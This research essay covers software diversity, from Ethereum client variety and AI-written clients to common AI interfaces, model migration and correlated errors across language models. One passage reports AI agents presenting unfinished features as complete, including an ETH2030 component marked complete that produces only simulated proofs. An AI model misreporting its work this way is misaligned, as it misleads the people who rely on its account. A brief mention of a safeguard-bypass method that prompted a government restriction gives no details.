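Better measurement can expose validators to attack. Adrian describes a 2025 study in which researchers used four observation nodes to locate more than 15% of Ethereum's validators within three days. An attacker could use the same method to choose targets. One proposal for a future version of Ethereum would give validators new keys every day. This would protect them but also remove traces that researchers use to measure concentration.

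Researchers at Nethermind are studying a way for validators to report their client in encrypted form, so that only the total becomes public. But a validator could still lie about its client.

### Publicity and promises from large firms

Publicity campaigns are cheap and seem to have reduced the shares of Prysm and Geth, but the effect may not last. Lighthouse grew to roughly half of the network after years of these campaigns.

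Commitments from staking firms can quickly change each client's share of validators because a few firms control so many of them. However, a firm that moves all its validators to another client, as Allnodes did, still depends on a single program. If firms regularly published how much stake they run on each client, customers could check whether they keep their promises.

### Letting several clients decide each vote

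Vero and Vouch can protect an individual validator as well as the network. The operator runs several clients and allows a vote only when at least a set number of them agree. For example, an operator might run three pairs of clients (Lighthouse with Geth, Teku with Besu, and Nimbus with Reth) and require at least two pairs to agree.

If Lighthouse crashes, Teku and Nimbus still agree, and the validator votes as usual. If Geth accepts an invalid block, Lighthouse votes for it, but the other two pairs follow the valid chain and outvote it. If two pairs crash, the validator doesn't vote and pays a small penalty. The arrangement fails if two pairs make the same mistake. On Holesky, Geth and Besu both accepted the same invalid block, so their pairs would have outvoted the one using Reth.

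The operator could require all three to agree, but then any single crash would silence the validator:

| What goes wrong | Two of three must agree | All three must agree |
|---|---|---|
| One pair crashes | correct vote | no vote |
| One pair accepts an invalid block | correct vote | no vote |
| Two pairs crash | no vote | no vote |
| Two pairs accept the same invalid block | wrong vote | no vote |
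| All three accept the same invalid block | wrong vote | wrong vote |

A missed vote costs very little and a wrong one can cost most of the deposit, so a very cautious operator might prefer the rule in the last column. But if most validators used that rule, a crash of one popular client could stop finality, even though many of them still had two working clients. Requiring two of three clients to agree is therefore better for the network in a crash, which is the more common kind of failure.

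Unlike an ordinary switch, this arrangement gives much of the added safety to the operator who pays for it. The operator can also keep a familiar client as one of the three, but needs more hardware and has more software to maintain. The arrangement also adds a risk, because a bug in Vouch, the program that compares the answers, could affect every validator that uses it. Vouch handled 11% of the relay's slots in December 2025, so it was not large enough to stop finality by itself. It also has modes that do not require agreement, so a validator running Vouch may not have this protection.

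Distributed validators do not guarantee variety either. Data Always looked at 5,000 slots whose proposers had identified themselves as distributed validators. In 38% of the slots for which the relay received a request, all the requests it received came from a single consensus client. Some machines may have contacted other relays, so the true share of single-client slots could be lower.

### Paying for proof of a minority client

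*Proving and Rewarding Client Diversity to Strengthen Resilience of Blockchain Networks* (Ron, He and Monperrus, 2024) proposes a way to check which client an operator runs, so that operators who run minority clients can be paid more. Proving everything a client does would take too much computation, so the operator proves only that a particular client's code carried out one small task, such as signing a block. A program on the blockchain checks the proof, updates its count of each client's use and pays the operator.

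The payment grows as the client's share shrinks. With three approved clients, the bonus applies up to a share of one third. If the largest bonus were 9 units and the smallest 3, an operator would earn 9 for running a client with almost no share, 6 for one with a sixth, and 3 for one with a third. Operators of a client with more than a third would receive a token amount to give them some reason to report what they run.

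Ron and colleagues tried two kinds of proof, each on a different function from Lighthouse:

| | Mathematical proof | Proof from secure hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Task | create a vote | sign a block |
| Normal running time | 15 microseconds | 1.4 milliseconds |
| Time to produce the proof | 59 seconds | 80 milliseconds |
| Cost to check it on Ethereum | about 290,000 gas | about 5.4 million gas |

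A simple payment on Ethereum uses 21,000 gas, the unit for charging for computation. Checking one mathematical proof uses as much gas as 14 such payments, and checking one hardware proof as much as 257. The mathematical proof is far too slow for a 12-second slot, even on a powerful workstation. The paper says the proof takes 39 million times as long as the task itself, but its own timings give 3.9 million. Hardware proofs are fast enough, but everyone has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and the reward has to exceed a considerable fee. The researchers suggest building the scheme into Ethereum's protocol to avoid the fee.

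They also tested the incentive with 12 validators on a private network. According to the method section, one client started with 83% of validators and the other two with 8.3% each, which fits a split of ten, one and one. The results section gives 70%, 20% and 10%, which 12 validators cannot produce exactly. After several hundred blocks, each client had a third of the validators.

The test is weak evidence of how real operators would behave, because the researchers programmed the validators to seek the highest reward and gave them no cost of switching. The three "clients" were also copies of Lighthouse, changed just enough to tell their code apart, so a bug in the unchanged code would have affected all of them. An operator might also cheat by using a minority client for the task that needs proof and Lighthouse for everything else. Somebody would have to decide which programs count as different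 clients, and AI may soon make that decision a frequent one.

### What AI has made cheap

In early 2026 a developer bet Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's co-founder, that one person using AI agents could write a client with the features planned up to 2030. After two weeks the result, ETH2030, had about 702,000 lines of code and covered 65 planned items, according to *702,000 Lines, 65 Roadmap Items, Two Weeks*. The AI cost an estimated $7,100, according to the project's own description, copied in Ecosyste.ms' *ETH2030* (2026).

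According to Bitcoinist's *Ethereum Roadmap Could Advance Faster With AI, Vitalik Buterin Says*, Buterin called ETH2030 impressive but expected "lots of critical bugs" and features that the AI had left unfinished but presented as complete. The project's description supports the second suspicion, since it marks the component for proving computations as complete but says elsewhere that it produces simulated proofs. The news report describes ETH2030 as syncing with the main network, but according to the March 2026 copy of the project's description, it had only begun looking for other nodes there. On the Sepolia test network, it had downloaded about 4% of the account data.

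ETH2030 also uses Geth as a library for running transactions, so a bug in that code would probably affect both clients. ETH2030 used Geth's code to pass all 36,126 of the Ethereum Foundation's tests of this function.

Vibehouse has a similar limitation. Dapplion, a Lighthouse developer, announced it as a copy of Lighthouse that AI agents would extend. In under 72 hours, the agents added a planned feature that moves the market for ready-made blocks into Ethereum's protocol. EtherWorld's *Vibehouse* reports that the client passed all the consensus specification tests and reached finality on a small test network. But it still contained Lighthouse's code, including any undiscovered bugs. Dapplion wanted to speed up development. He said client teams often wait for the one or two people they trust to review changes, and faster coding by itself gives those people more to review.

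An experiment on Rootstock, a blockchain linked to Bitcoin, came closer to producing an independent client. Rootstock has no formal specification and one established client, rskj, which is written in Java. A developer who wrote no code himself had an AI agent write another client in Rust. Rootstock reports that the new code often looked reasonable, compiled and passed its tests, but failed on real blocks. Many of the errors came from small differences between Java and Rust that had accidentally become part of Rootstock's rules, as Bitcoin's lock limit once did.

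The agent repeatedly ran the client, studied each failure, wrote a test and fixed the code, until the client could follow the entire chain. As with Hornet Node, following the chain does not show that the client would reject invalid blocks. The agent also copied rskj's behaviour, so it may have copied rskj's mistakes. The developer warned that nobody had reviewed the client's security and that it should not be used with real money.

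For an operator, the amount of code matters much less than how well it has been checked. Ethrex, a newer Ethereum client, has about 100,000 lines, a seventh as many as ETH2030. LambdaClass, which develops Ethrex, says that the client has completed an external audit and that validators on the main network use it. Buterin suggested using half of AI's gains for speed and half for security, with the security half going to more tests, mathematical proofs of correctness and several versions of the same component. He still expected a lot of work on "bugs and inconsistencies between implementations", according to AMBCrypto.

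### Do AI-written versions share mistakes?

Several AI-written versions of a program help most if they fail on different inputs. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether versions written by different people fail independently. They had 27 students write the same program separately and found that the programs failed on the same inputs much more often than chance would predict.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI. Each agent received Knight and Leveson's original specification for a program that examines radar points and decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. The researchers tried 23 models, each running in one of five coding tools, in three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed 200 initial tests. The researchers ran these 48 programs on a million random inputs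 and compared every answer with that of a reference program.

Twenty-seven programs never failed. But in 429 cases, at least two programs failed on the same input, compared with the 115 cases expected if their failures had been independent. Using different languages or tools did not eliminate these shared failures. There were 146 pairs in which the two programs were written in different languages and both had failures. In 81 of them, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

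Most of the shared failures came from one geometry mistake. The programs had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, but many instead measured the circle that passes through all three points. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. If the given radius were 6, these programs would wrongly report that the points do not fit.

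The researchers then let programs vote in groups of three. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. Much of this improvement came from outvoting one very bad program, which failed 10,469 times and accounted for 56% of all failures. Without that program, the average for single programs would have been about 173.

The remaining failures suggest that two programs with the same mistake could outvote a correct one in nearly a third of the possible groups of three. Eighteen programs failed between 100 and 1,000 times each, and the results suggest that nearly all of them failed on the same 419 or so inputs. Of the 17,296 possible groups, 5,406 contain at least two of these 18 programs, which is close to the 5,452 groups that failed at least once.

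The experiment covers a single specification, and most of its failures come from one error. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tests programs that 12 models wrote in five languages for 224 programming-contest problems. It discards the 41% of programs that failed three basic tests, then calculates how many failures each remaining pair should share by chance. If one program fails six of 30 tests and another fails five, chance predicts one shared failure (6 × 5 / 30). On average, about 66% of pairs shared significantly more failures than chance would predict on ordinary inputs, and about 72% did on extreme ones.

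They also measured how much of the improvement possible under independence the programs achieved by voting:

| Programs in the vote | Drawn from different models | Drawn from the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 44% | 27% |
| Five | 44% | 24% |

Using different models therefore helped more than repeated attempts by one model, but still achieved less than half of the possible gain. Changing the language helped less, and changing the prompt hardly mattered. The reported chance of passing every test rose from 88% for one program to 91% for five. These two figures may be unreliable, because the paper's other counts imply that only about 68% of the admitted programs passed every test, which is hard to reconcile with the 88%.

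No combination did better than the best single model. GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, scored 98% alone, while the best pair of models scored 97%. Someone who knows which model is best may gain more by using it alone than by adding weaker ones. Nogueira and colleagues did not test the largest models. Ron and colleagues included some of the leading models of early 2026, and none of the admitted programs written with OpenAI's Codex tool failed on any of the million inputs. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, but neither study shows whether their remaining mistakes would be independent.

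Even versions with related faults can be useful for differential testing, since a program with the circle mistake would give different results from the programs among the 27 that never failed. A cheap AI-written client could help test Geth or Lighthouse this way without controlling any stake. But to spread validators out, operators would also have to trust it with their deposits. Ethereum already has audited minority clients that most operators do not use.

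## What would a common interface for AI models have to specify?

An Ethereum operator who distrusts Lighthouse can install Teku instead, because both follow the same specification. Some engineers want the same freedom with language models. An application would send its requests through a shared interface, and its owner could replace the model or run several side by side.

*AI Resilience & Diversity* (Spleiss, 2024), an article for the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, recommends that people "standardize critical interfaces" and leave room for different solutions behind them. One of Spleiss's examples is the fire hydrant, which was standardised after the Great Baltimore Fire of 1904. Spleiss also warns that systems built to one standard can share its vulnerabilities, as DNS resolvers did with KeyTrap. The article argues mostly by analogy. An interface that fixes the format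 of a language model's replies leaves much more unspecified than a hydrant standard does, because a model makes decisions and a hydrant only has to deliver water.

### The format of requests and replies

Applications reach a model through an API (application programming interface), the set of commands that a provider's server accepts. In October 2026 each provider still had a different API, and switching providers often required extensive changes to an application's code, as Deutscher (2026) reported in *Agentic AI Foundation adds four more open-source AI tools*. According to *LLM-Rosetta* (2026), for example, Anthropic's API has a separate field for the developer's standing instructions, Google's divides content into "parts", and OpenAI has two formats. Translating directly between these four formats takes 12 translators, one in each direction for every pair. A common format would reduce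 that to eight, because each format would need only one translator to the common format and one from it. The reduction grows with the number of formats.

Open Responses, which OpenAI and several partners launched in January 2026, is a proposal for such a common format. It is based on OpenAI's newer interface, the Responses API. Its basic unit is the item, which can be a message, a request to use a tool, or a piece of the model's reasoning. An item is "in progress" while the model produces it, "completed" when it is finished, and "incomplete" if the model reaches its output limit first. The server can send an item in small pieces called streaming events, so that users see a reply as it forms. Open Responses' *Specification* sets the order of these events and their fields.

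Suppose a customer asks a shop's AI assistant, "Where is my jacket?" The assistant can use the function get_order, which looks up orders in the shop's database.

1. The shop's application sends the provider's server the customer's message, the name of a model and a description of get_order.
2. The model needs the order's details, so the server announces a new item, a call to get_order, with the state "in progress".
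3. Further events deliver the details of the call, such as the order number, and the item's state changes to "completed".
4. The application runs get_order itself and sends the result in a second request, labelled with the identifier of the call.
5. The server opens a message item, streams the text "Your jacket left the warehouse on Tuesday" and closes the item. A last event marks the whole response as completed.

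Open Responses' *Acceptance Tests* check whether a server follows the format. One of the 17 tests sends a simple message and checks the structure of the reply. Another defines a function and checks that the server returns a function call. A third leaves out the model's name and expects an error. The tests don't check whether a reply is true or sensible, so a program that returned prewritten replies in the right format could probably pass them. Willison (2026), in *Open Responses*, welcomed the specification but noted that there were no equivalent tests for client applications. The QUIC tests, by contrast, check both clients and servers by pairing every client with every server.

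Changing provider in the middle of a conversation is harder than changing between conversations. An application can normally continue a conversation by sending the new message and the identifier of the previous response, but another company's server would not have that response. The application would have to resend the whole history, and some of it might be useless to the new model. Providers may return a model's reasoning in their own encrypted form. They may also add types of item that other servers need not support, such as OpenAI's web search.

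### Connections to tools and data

In the jacket example, the shop's developers connected get_order to a single application. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, lets them offer it to many applications. The shop puts its database behind an MCP server. An AI application requests a list of tools from the server, passes the tool descriptions to its model and forwards the model's calls to the server. The server can also list documents and ready-made prompts (instructions for a model).

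In older versions of the Model Context Protocol, the application and server began with an exchange to agree on a protocol version and features. The protocol's changelog (2026) records that the 28 July version removed this exchange. Each request now carries the version and the application's capabilities, which makes it easier to spread requests over several machines. To keep information between calls, a server issues an identifier that the application sends back with the next call.

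Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund within the Linux Foundation, in December 2025. The foundation's board decides on budgets and new projects, but the MCP project kept full control over its technical direction, according to the Model Context Protocol (2025) blog. Its two Lead Maintainers can veto any decision by the other maintainers, and they appoint and remove the Core Maintainers, the group below them. Companies have no reserved seats, according to the project's governance page, and an engineer from Amazon Web Services joined the Core Maintainers in April 2026. But both Lead Maintainers, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, work for Anthropic, so its employees can still block any change.

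### Two valid replies with opposite decisions

Suppose the customer writes that the jacket's zip broke after five weeks and asks for a refund. The shop has instructed the assistant to allow refunds within 30 days and to be fair about faulty goods. The application sends the same request to two models, both of which can use a function called issue_refund.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Type of item | function call | message |
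| Content | issue_refund, order 1182, £80 | "The 30 days have passed, but we can repair the zip." |
| State | completed | completed |
| Valid format | yes | yes |
| Outcome | the customer gets £80 | the customer gets no money |

By default, Open Responses lets a model choose whether to call a tool or reply directly, "based on its judgment of what best satisfies the request". MCP would carry model A's call to the shop's system, but it has no rule about whether the model should have made that call. The standards also don't specify when a model should refuse. If a nurse asks what dose of a drug is lethal, one model may give the figure and another may decline, and both replies are valid messages.

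When Geth and Nethermind calculate different balances from the same block, at least one of them has a bug, because Ethereum's specification allows only one result. Neither Open Responses nor MCP defines a single correct result for the refund. Model A may have been too generous or model B too strict, or both may have made a reasonable choice under a vague instruction. The same model may even decide differently on an identical request, because most services pick words partly at random.

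Differential testing is therefore much less informative for language models than for Ethereum clients, which rarely disagree. If two models disagreed on 5% of a shop's 10,000 daily requests, staff would have 500 cases a day to review, and many would involve no fault. The disagreements would still help the shop find where its instructions are unclear.

The shop can then write a better rule, such as one that allows refunds on faulty goods for a year. Under that rule, Model B's reply would be wrong. The shop can also take the decision away from the models. In Open Responses, the allowed_tools setting lists the functions a model may use for a given request, and the server must block calls to any others. If the shop's own code checks the date and leaves issue_refund off the list, neither model can issue a refund. Models become easier to interchange as ordinary code makes more of the decisions,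 but the shop then benefits less from their judgment.

### Testing behaviour with a score

Open models come closest to having a specification of behaviour. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that determine a model's output, so many companies can run the same model and compare their results with the developer's. OpenAI's *Verifying gpt-oss implementations* describes two kinds of test for companies that run its gpt-oss models. The first checks the format of replies and whether the model calls the right function. A success rate above 90% counts as a pass, but OpenAI cautions that this test "does not guarantee full accuracy".

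The second kind compares the model's scores on standard exams with OpenAI's own. For AIME, a mathematics competition, the model makes 16 attempts at each problem. The 2025 competition had 30 problems, which gives 480 answers. If half of them are correct, the standard error of the score is at most

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 480) ≈ 0.023,

or 2.3 percentage points. A fault that lowered the score by one or two points could easily go unnoticed, whereas Ethereum's shared tests catch a single wrong balance.

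Services that run the same model can differ by much more than that. *Token Arena* (2026) compares 19 services running gpt-oss-120B, the larger of OpenAI's two models. The fastest produced text 12 times as quickly as the slowest, and the highest price was three times the lowest. Scores on AIME ranged from 41.5% to 51.0%, a difference of 9.5 points, although the caption above these scores gives the gap as 12.5. The paper attributes the gap to "Turbo" versions that use an 8-bit number format.

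*When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) likewise concludes that a model's name is "not a sufficient operational unit". It lists possible differences between services, including how much text they accept and the safety filters around the model. A common interface would therefore have to identify the host and its settings as well as the model. Otherwise an application could request the same model from two providers and get noticeably different behaviour.

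### One company's API as the reference

*Multi-Provider Extensions for Agentic AI Inference APIs* (Chen, Jalil and Cocker, 2026), an Internet-Draft by three engineers from Red Hat and Verizon, proposes an interface for using several providers at once. An application sets the model's name to "auto" and sends its request to a router, which chooses a provider. The application can limit the cost or delay and ask the router to try another provider if the first one fails. The reply includes the names of the provider and model used.

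In the draft's example, an application requests the value of x if 3x + 7 = 22. A specialised reasoning model returns 5. When no such model is available, the router sends the question to another company's model with extra instructions, and that model also returns 5. Failover works well here because the question has one right answer. With the refund request, an outage at one provider rather than another could change whether the customer got £80. An application can also require a minimum quality between 0 and 1, but the setting's definition does not include a way to measure quality.

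The draft treats OpenAI's Responses API as a reference standard, "analogous to how HTTP serves as a standard protocol", although OpenAI can change its API at will and the IETF maintains HTTP through an open process. The draft's examples also send requests to the address of the Responses API but use the field names "messages" and "choices" from OpenAI's older format. Someone working only from the text would have to guess which format to implement. The IETF's two-implementation rule helps expose gaps like this. The draft was due to expire on 15 September 2026.

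Still, starting from a product that developers already use has advantages. OpenAI's customers would need few changes to use Open Responses, and other companies had already built compatible servers. InfoQ's *Open Responses Specification Enables Unified Agentic LLM Workflows* quotes the developer Rituraj Pramanik, who called an open standard based on OpenAI's API "slightly ironic, but practical". The history of OSI also shows that a committee's design can lose to working software.

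The drawback is that OpenAI gets a head start. Its competitors would have to adapt to its format, as The Decoder's *OpenAI wants its API format to become the industry standard* points out. New features may also reach OpenAI's product first. In February 2026 OpenAI added compression of long conversations to its own API, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI upgrades Responses API with features built specifically for long-running AI agents*. The Open Responses specification and tests now include it too. A competitor with a different approach would have to offer it as an extension, which applications cannot expect other servers to support.

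OpenAI has since given up some formal control. On 22 October 2026 the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced that OpenAI had contributed Open Responses to it. The foundation's chief technology officer, Manik Surtani, said that "a protocol owned by one vendor is private property," as Vaughan-Nichols (2026) reported in *Agentic AI Foundation Adds Four New Open Agent Projects*.

Under Open Responses' *Technical Charter* (2026), a committee of the project's maintainers makes decisions, including on new maintainers, by majority vote. If most of them worked for OpenAI, the company could keep control in practice. The charter's mission statement still describes the project as "built on the OpenAI Responses API". However, anyone may copy the specification and develop it separately under the licences. A separate version would split the common interface, but the possibility gives the committee a reason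 not to favour one company too openly.

The ready-made format is probably worth adopting despite these risks. If the committee later made bad changes, developers could write software to translate between the old format and a new one, though they have no comparable way to translate one model's judgment into another's.

### Support from the large AI companies

MCP has much wider support than Open Responses. The table uses the list of backers on the Open Responses home page in July 2026 and the MCP project's December 2025 announcement, preserved in API Evangelist's *MCP joins the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025).

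| Company | Listed backer of Open Responses | Products that support MCP |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | yes | ChatGPT |
| Anthropic | no | Claude |
| Google | no | Gemini |
| Microsoft | no | Copilot, Visual Studio Code |

The other backers of Open Responses include Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, Databricks and Hugging Face. A backer does not necessarily run a server that passes the tests, and the contribution to the foundation in October did not by itself add Anthropic or Google as backers.

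Applications can still reach these companies' models through OpenRouter, another backer, which passes requests on to many providers. Willison expected this to make almost every existing model available through Open Responses. But an application that reached all its models this way would lose access to all of them if OpenRouter failed.

Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports over 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's software libraries, four times as many as at the start of the year. Automated systems often download the same library repeatedly, so the number of developers using MCP must be far smaller.

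The difference in support is understandable, because adopting MCP gives a company's model access to more tools, while adopting Open Responses makes it easier for the company's customers to leave.

### What breaks when a model is replaced

Many developers have to replace models whether they want to or not, because providers withdraw old ones. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) puts the cycle at roughly 12 months. *When the Model Retires* (2026) measures how much code developers of open-source applications changed when they moved to another model:

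| Type of application | Median files changed | Median lines changed |
|---|---|---|
| Sends prompts only | 2 | 6 |
| Uses tools or acts as an agent | 5 | 63 |
| Retrieves documents for the model | 7 | 155 |
| Uses a model with extra training | 14 | 693 |

In 94% of migrations, developers had to edit the program itself because they had written the model's name into it. Only about one in 25 added a layer of code to make later changes easier. An interface like Open Responses could reduce these edits, though it could not transfer extra training from one model to another.

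Line counts leave out most of the work of checking the new model's behaviour. *Prompt Migration* (2025) describes how Tursio, a software company, ran a set of tests on the new model, rewrote the prompts for the tasks that failed and repeated the tests until all passed. The first migration took a couple of months. With the tests in place, later ones took a couple of weeks.

The evidence is less clear on how often a prompt needs rewriting. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tested models on 400 reasoning questions, using prompts tuned for other models. Accuracy was on average 1.4% lower than with no tuned prompt. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), 31 of 49 such transfers improved the results, 16 made them worse and two changed nothing. One transferred prompt raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy on chess puzzles from 14.49% to 17.59%.

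*How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) found that prompts cut down to their essentials for one model usually worked on five others, but one written for a Qwen model failed on all five when the models ran without randomness. An operator who changes models therefore has to test whether a prompt still works.

Averages can also hide many individual changes. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, models gave the same answer with a borrowed prompt as without it 90.4% of the time. About 38 of the 400 answers changed, but the number of correct answers fell by only about six because most of the gains and losses cancelled out. If the answers had been refund decisions, a shop tracking only its average accuracy would have missed most of the customers whose outcome changed.

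*Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) measures how reliably three models kept to their rules under pressure. Gemma did so 97.1% of the time, DeepSeek 94.5% and GLM 93.8%. Replacing Gemma with GLM would more than double the rate of broken rules, from 2.9% to 6.2%. The size of that 3.3 percentage point gap is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.7 to 6.2 points.

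Tools can fail for reasons that have little to do with a model's judgment. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) explains that one function may need different descriptions on different servers. In OpenAI's strict mode, for example, developers must mark every field as required and allow an empty value in the optional ones. Some servers extract function calls from the model's text with software written for that model. If this software misreads a call, an operator who has switched models may wrongly blame the new one.

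An operator who wants a second model as a backup therefore has to prepare it before the first one fails. The backup needs its own prompts and function descriptions, and it has to pass the application's tests. If providers replace each model about once a year, keeping two ready means about two migrations a year. The operator could send the backup a small share of real requests to catch problems that the tests miss. This preparation would keep the application running through an outage at one provider, but it would protect users from wrong answers only if the two models made different mistakes.

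## Would different AI models behind one interface fail independently?

A backup model can protect an application against both outages and wrong answers. Outages are easy to detect, and an application that uses a common format such as Open Responses can switch models within seconds. Wrong answers are harder to detect because they often look just like right ones, so the application has no signal to switch.

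### Outages and withdrawn models

On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed within about half an hour of each other. International Business Times' *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports* puts the start of ChatGPT's outage at 10:58 a.m. Eastern time. OpenAI blamed a routing error and said it had fixed it within about an hour. SpaceX attributed Grok's outage to a failure at its computing centre in Memphis, Tennessee. Anthropic reported errors in three of its Opus models but did not publish a detailed explanation.

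CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* leaves open whether the outages overlapped by coincidence or because of a shared dependency that outsiders cannot see. Microsoft's Azure cloud also had problems that morning, and dpa-AFX's *ChatGPT, Claude And Grok Hit Outages At The Same Time* (2026) mentions speculation that these contributed. Users leaving one service could also have overloaded the others.

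If each service had one serious outage a week at a random time, outages at all three would start within the same half hour by coincidence about once in 700 years. If outages happened only during the 40 busiest hours of the week, the coincidence would occur about once in 40 years. That rarity is a reason to suspect some connection, but OpenAI and SpaceX gave separate explanations, and nobody has published evidence against either one.

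Cursor, a coding tool that uses models from several companies, also had problems, which it blamed on Grok and Claude. Gemini had less trouble, so an application already set up to use Gemini as a backup would probably have kept running. Google's AI Studio had difficulty serving newly created access keys that day, which could have stopped someone who signed up only after ChatGPT failed.

The backup also needs spare capacity. If three suppliers have equal market shares and one fails, each of the others has to handle 50% more requests. The DNS root handled twice its normal traffic in June 2026, but a root server only looks up a short record. A language model needs expensive chips for every reply, so AI suppliers probably keep much less spare capacity.

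A supplier can also lose the right to offer a model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive* (Aydoğan Ağlarcı, 2026) reports that three days later the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. The government was worried about a method of bypassing the model's safeguards. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and access began to return the next day, after about 18 days.

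Renting the same model through a second cloud would not have helped, because Anthropic had to restore Fable 5 separately on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst quoted in InfoCom's *Οι ΗΠΑ άρουν τους περιορισμούς στα μοντέλα Fable 5 και Mythos 5* (2026), reached the same conclusion.

Even a second model from the same company would have helped, because Claude Opus 4.8 stayed available throughout. But the application's owner had to know that the application was using Fable 5. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to check model names, aliases and fallback settings, because some software switches to the newest model automatically.

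A second American supplier gives less protection against the American government. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI was also asked to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Anthropic argued that other companies' models could find the same software flaws without any bypass, and that applying this standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". If the government had done so, every American supplier's newest model could have become unavailable for the same reason. An operator worried about this could keep an open model on its own machines, though it may be weaker.

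### When two models agree on a wrong answer

Operators sometimes use a second model to check the first. Suppose two models answer yes-or-no questions, and each is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of cases. If the errors are correlated, the formula gains a second term. With an error rate *p* and a correlation *ρ*, the share of cases in which both are wrong is

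p² + ρ × p(1 − p) = 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055,

or 5.5% for a correlation of 0.5.

Now suppose the operator acts automatically when the models agree and asks a person to decide when they don't. In 1,000 cases:

| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 810 | 855 |
| Models disagree, so a person decides | 180 | 90 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 55 |
| Error rate of the automatic decisions | 1.2% | 6.0% |

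The correlated pair is still better than one model alone, which would make 100 mistakes. But it lets through more than five times as many mistakes as an independent pair. It also looks more successful, because the models agree more often and staff have half as many cases to review. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* (2026) warns that a shared failure can look like confirmation. The operator can detect shared failures by having people check a random sample of the cases on which the models agreed. In a sample of 200, they would find about 12 mistakes if the correlation were 0.5, and two or three if the errors were independent.

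### How often models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. They counted how often two models chose the same wrong option when both were wrong:

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong option | Expected if models picked wrong options at random |
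|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

These percentages cover only the questions that both models got wrong. To apply them to the example above, suppose the two models answer multiple-choice questions and are both wrong in 5.5% of cases. If they choose the same wrong option 60% of the time, a wrong answer passes the agreement check in 3.3% of all cases.

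Models from the same company agreed more often on their mistakes, by 6.6 percentage points on HuggingFace and 2.2 on Helm. Sharing a base architecture added 7.6 points on HuggingFace, and models of similar size also agreed more. Accurate models made more similar mistakes even if they came from different companies, so an operator who picks the two best models tends to get a highly correlated pair. That pair may still be the right choice, because two models that each err 5% of the time, with a correlation of 0.7, are both wrong in 3.6% of cases, less than the 5.5% in the example.

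Models from different companies can also fail in the same way. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although the researchers knew of no public link between the two. An inventory of each model's origins would help, as would an inventory of libraries for Ethereum clients, but AI companies rarely publish enough to compile one.

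In another test, 20 models rated how well 60 CVs matched 30 job descriptions. Kim and colleagues used the ratings to simulate firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Some of these were presumably weak candidates whom 20 careful recruiters would also have rejected, so not all of the difference comes from shared mistakes.

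These models are now old, but a more recent test had similar results. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions. Nogueira and colleagues also found that, for AI-written code, no group of models voting together beat the best single model.

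### Forecasts that miss in the same direction

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, gave GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro 568 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes from the forecasting site Metaculus. A model's error was its stated probability minus the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. If a model gave an event a 70% chance and it did not happen, the error was 0.7.

The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.742 for Claude and Gemini to 0.822 for GPT-4o and Claude. With an average correlation of 0.77 and errors of similar size, averaging the three forecasts would reduce the error variance by only about 15%, compared with 67% if the errors were independent. All three models also overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, and averaging cannot remove a shared bias.

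Spiro warns that the models may have seen some outcomes during training, since the questions closed between 2019 and 2025. He flagged the 27.1% of questions that all three models got right with more than 95% confidence. Without these, the average correlation was 0.78, so this kind of leakage does not explain the result. The filter would miss a question whose outcome only one or two of the models had seen.

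The correlations are hard to interpret because every forecaster's error contains the same outcome. Two people who independently answer 50% to every question have perfectly correlated errors. Spiro compares the models with human forecasters, whose errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from earlier research, not from people answering these 568 questions. All three models are also much less capable than those of late 2026. The study is good evidence that averaging these three models' forecasts gained little, but weaker evidence that the models reasoned alike.

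### The study of 67 models

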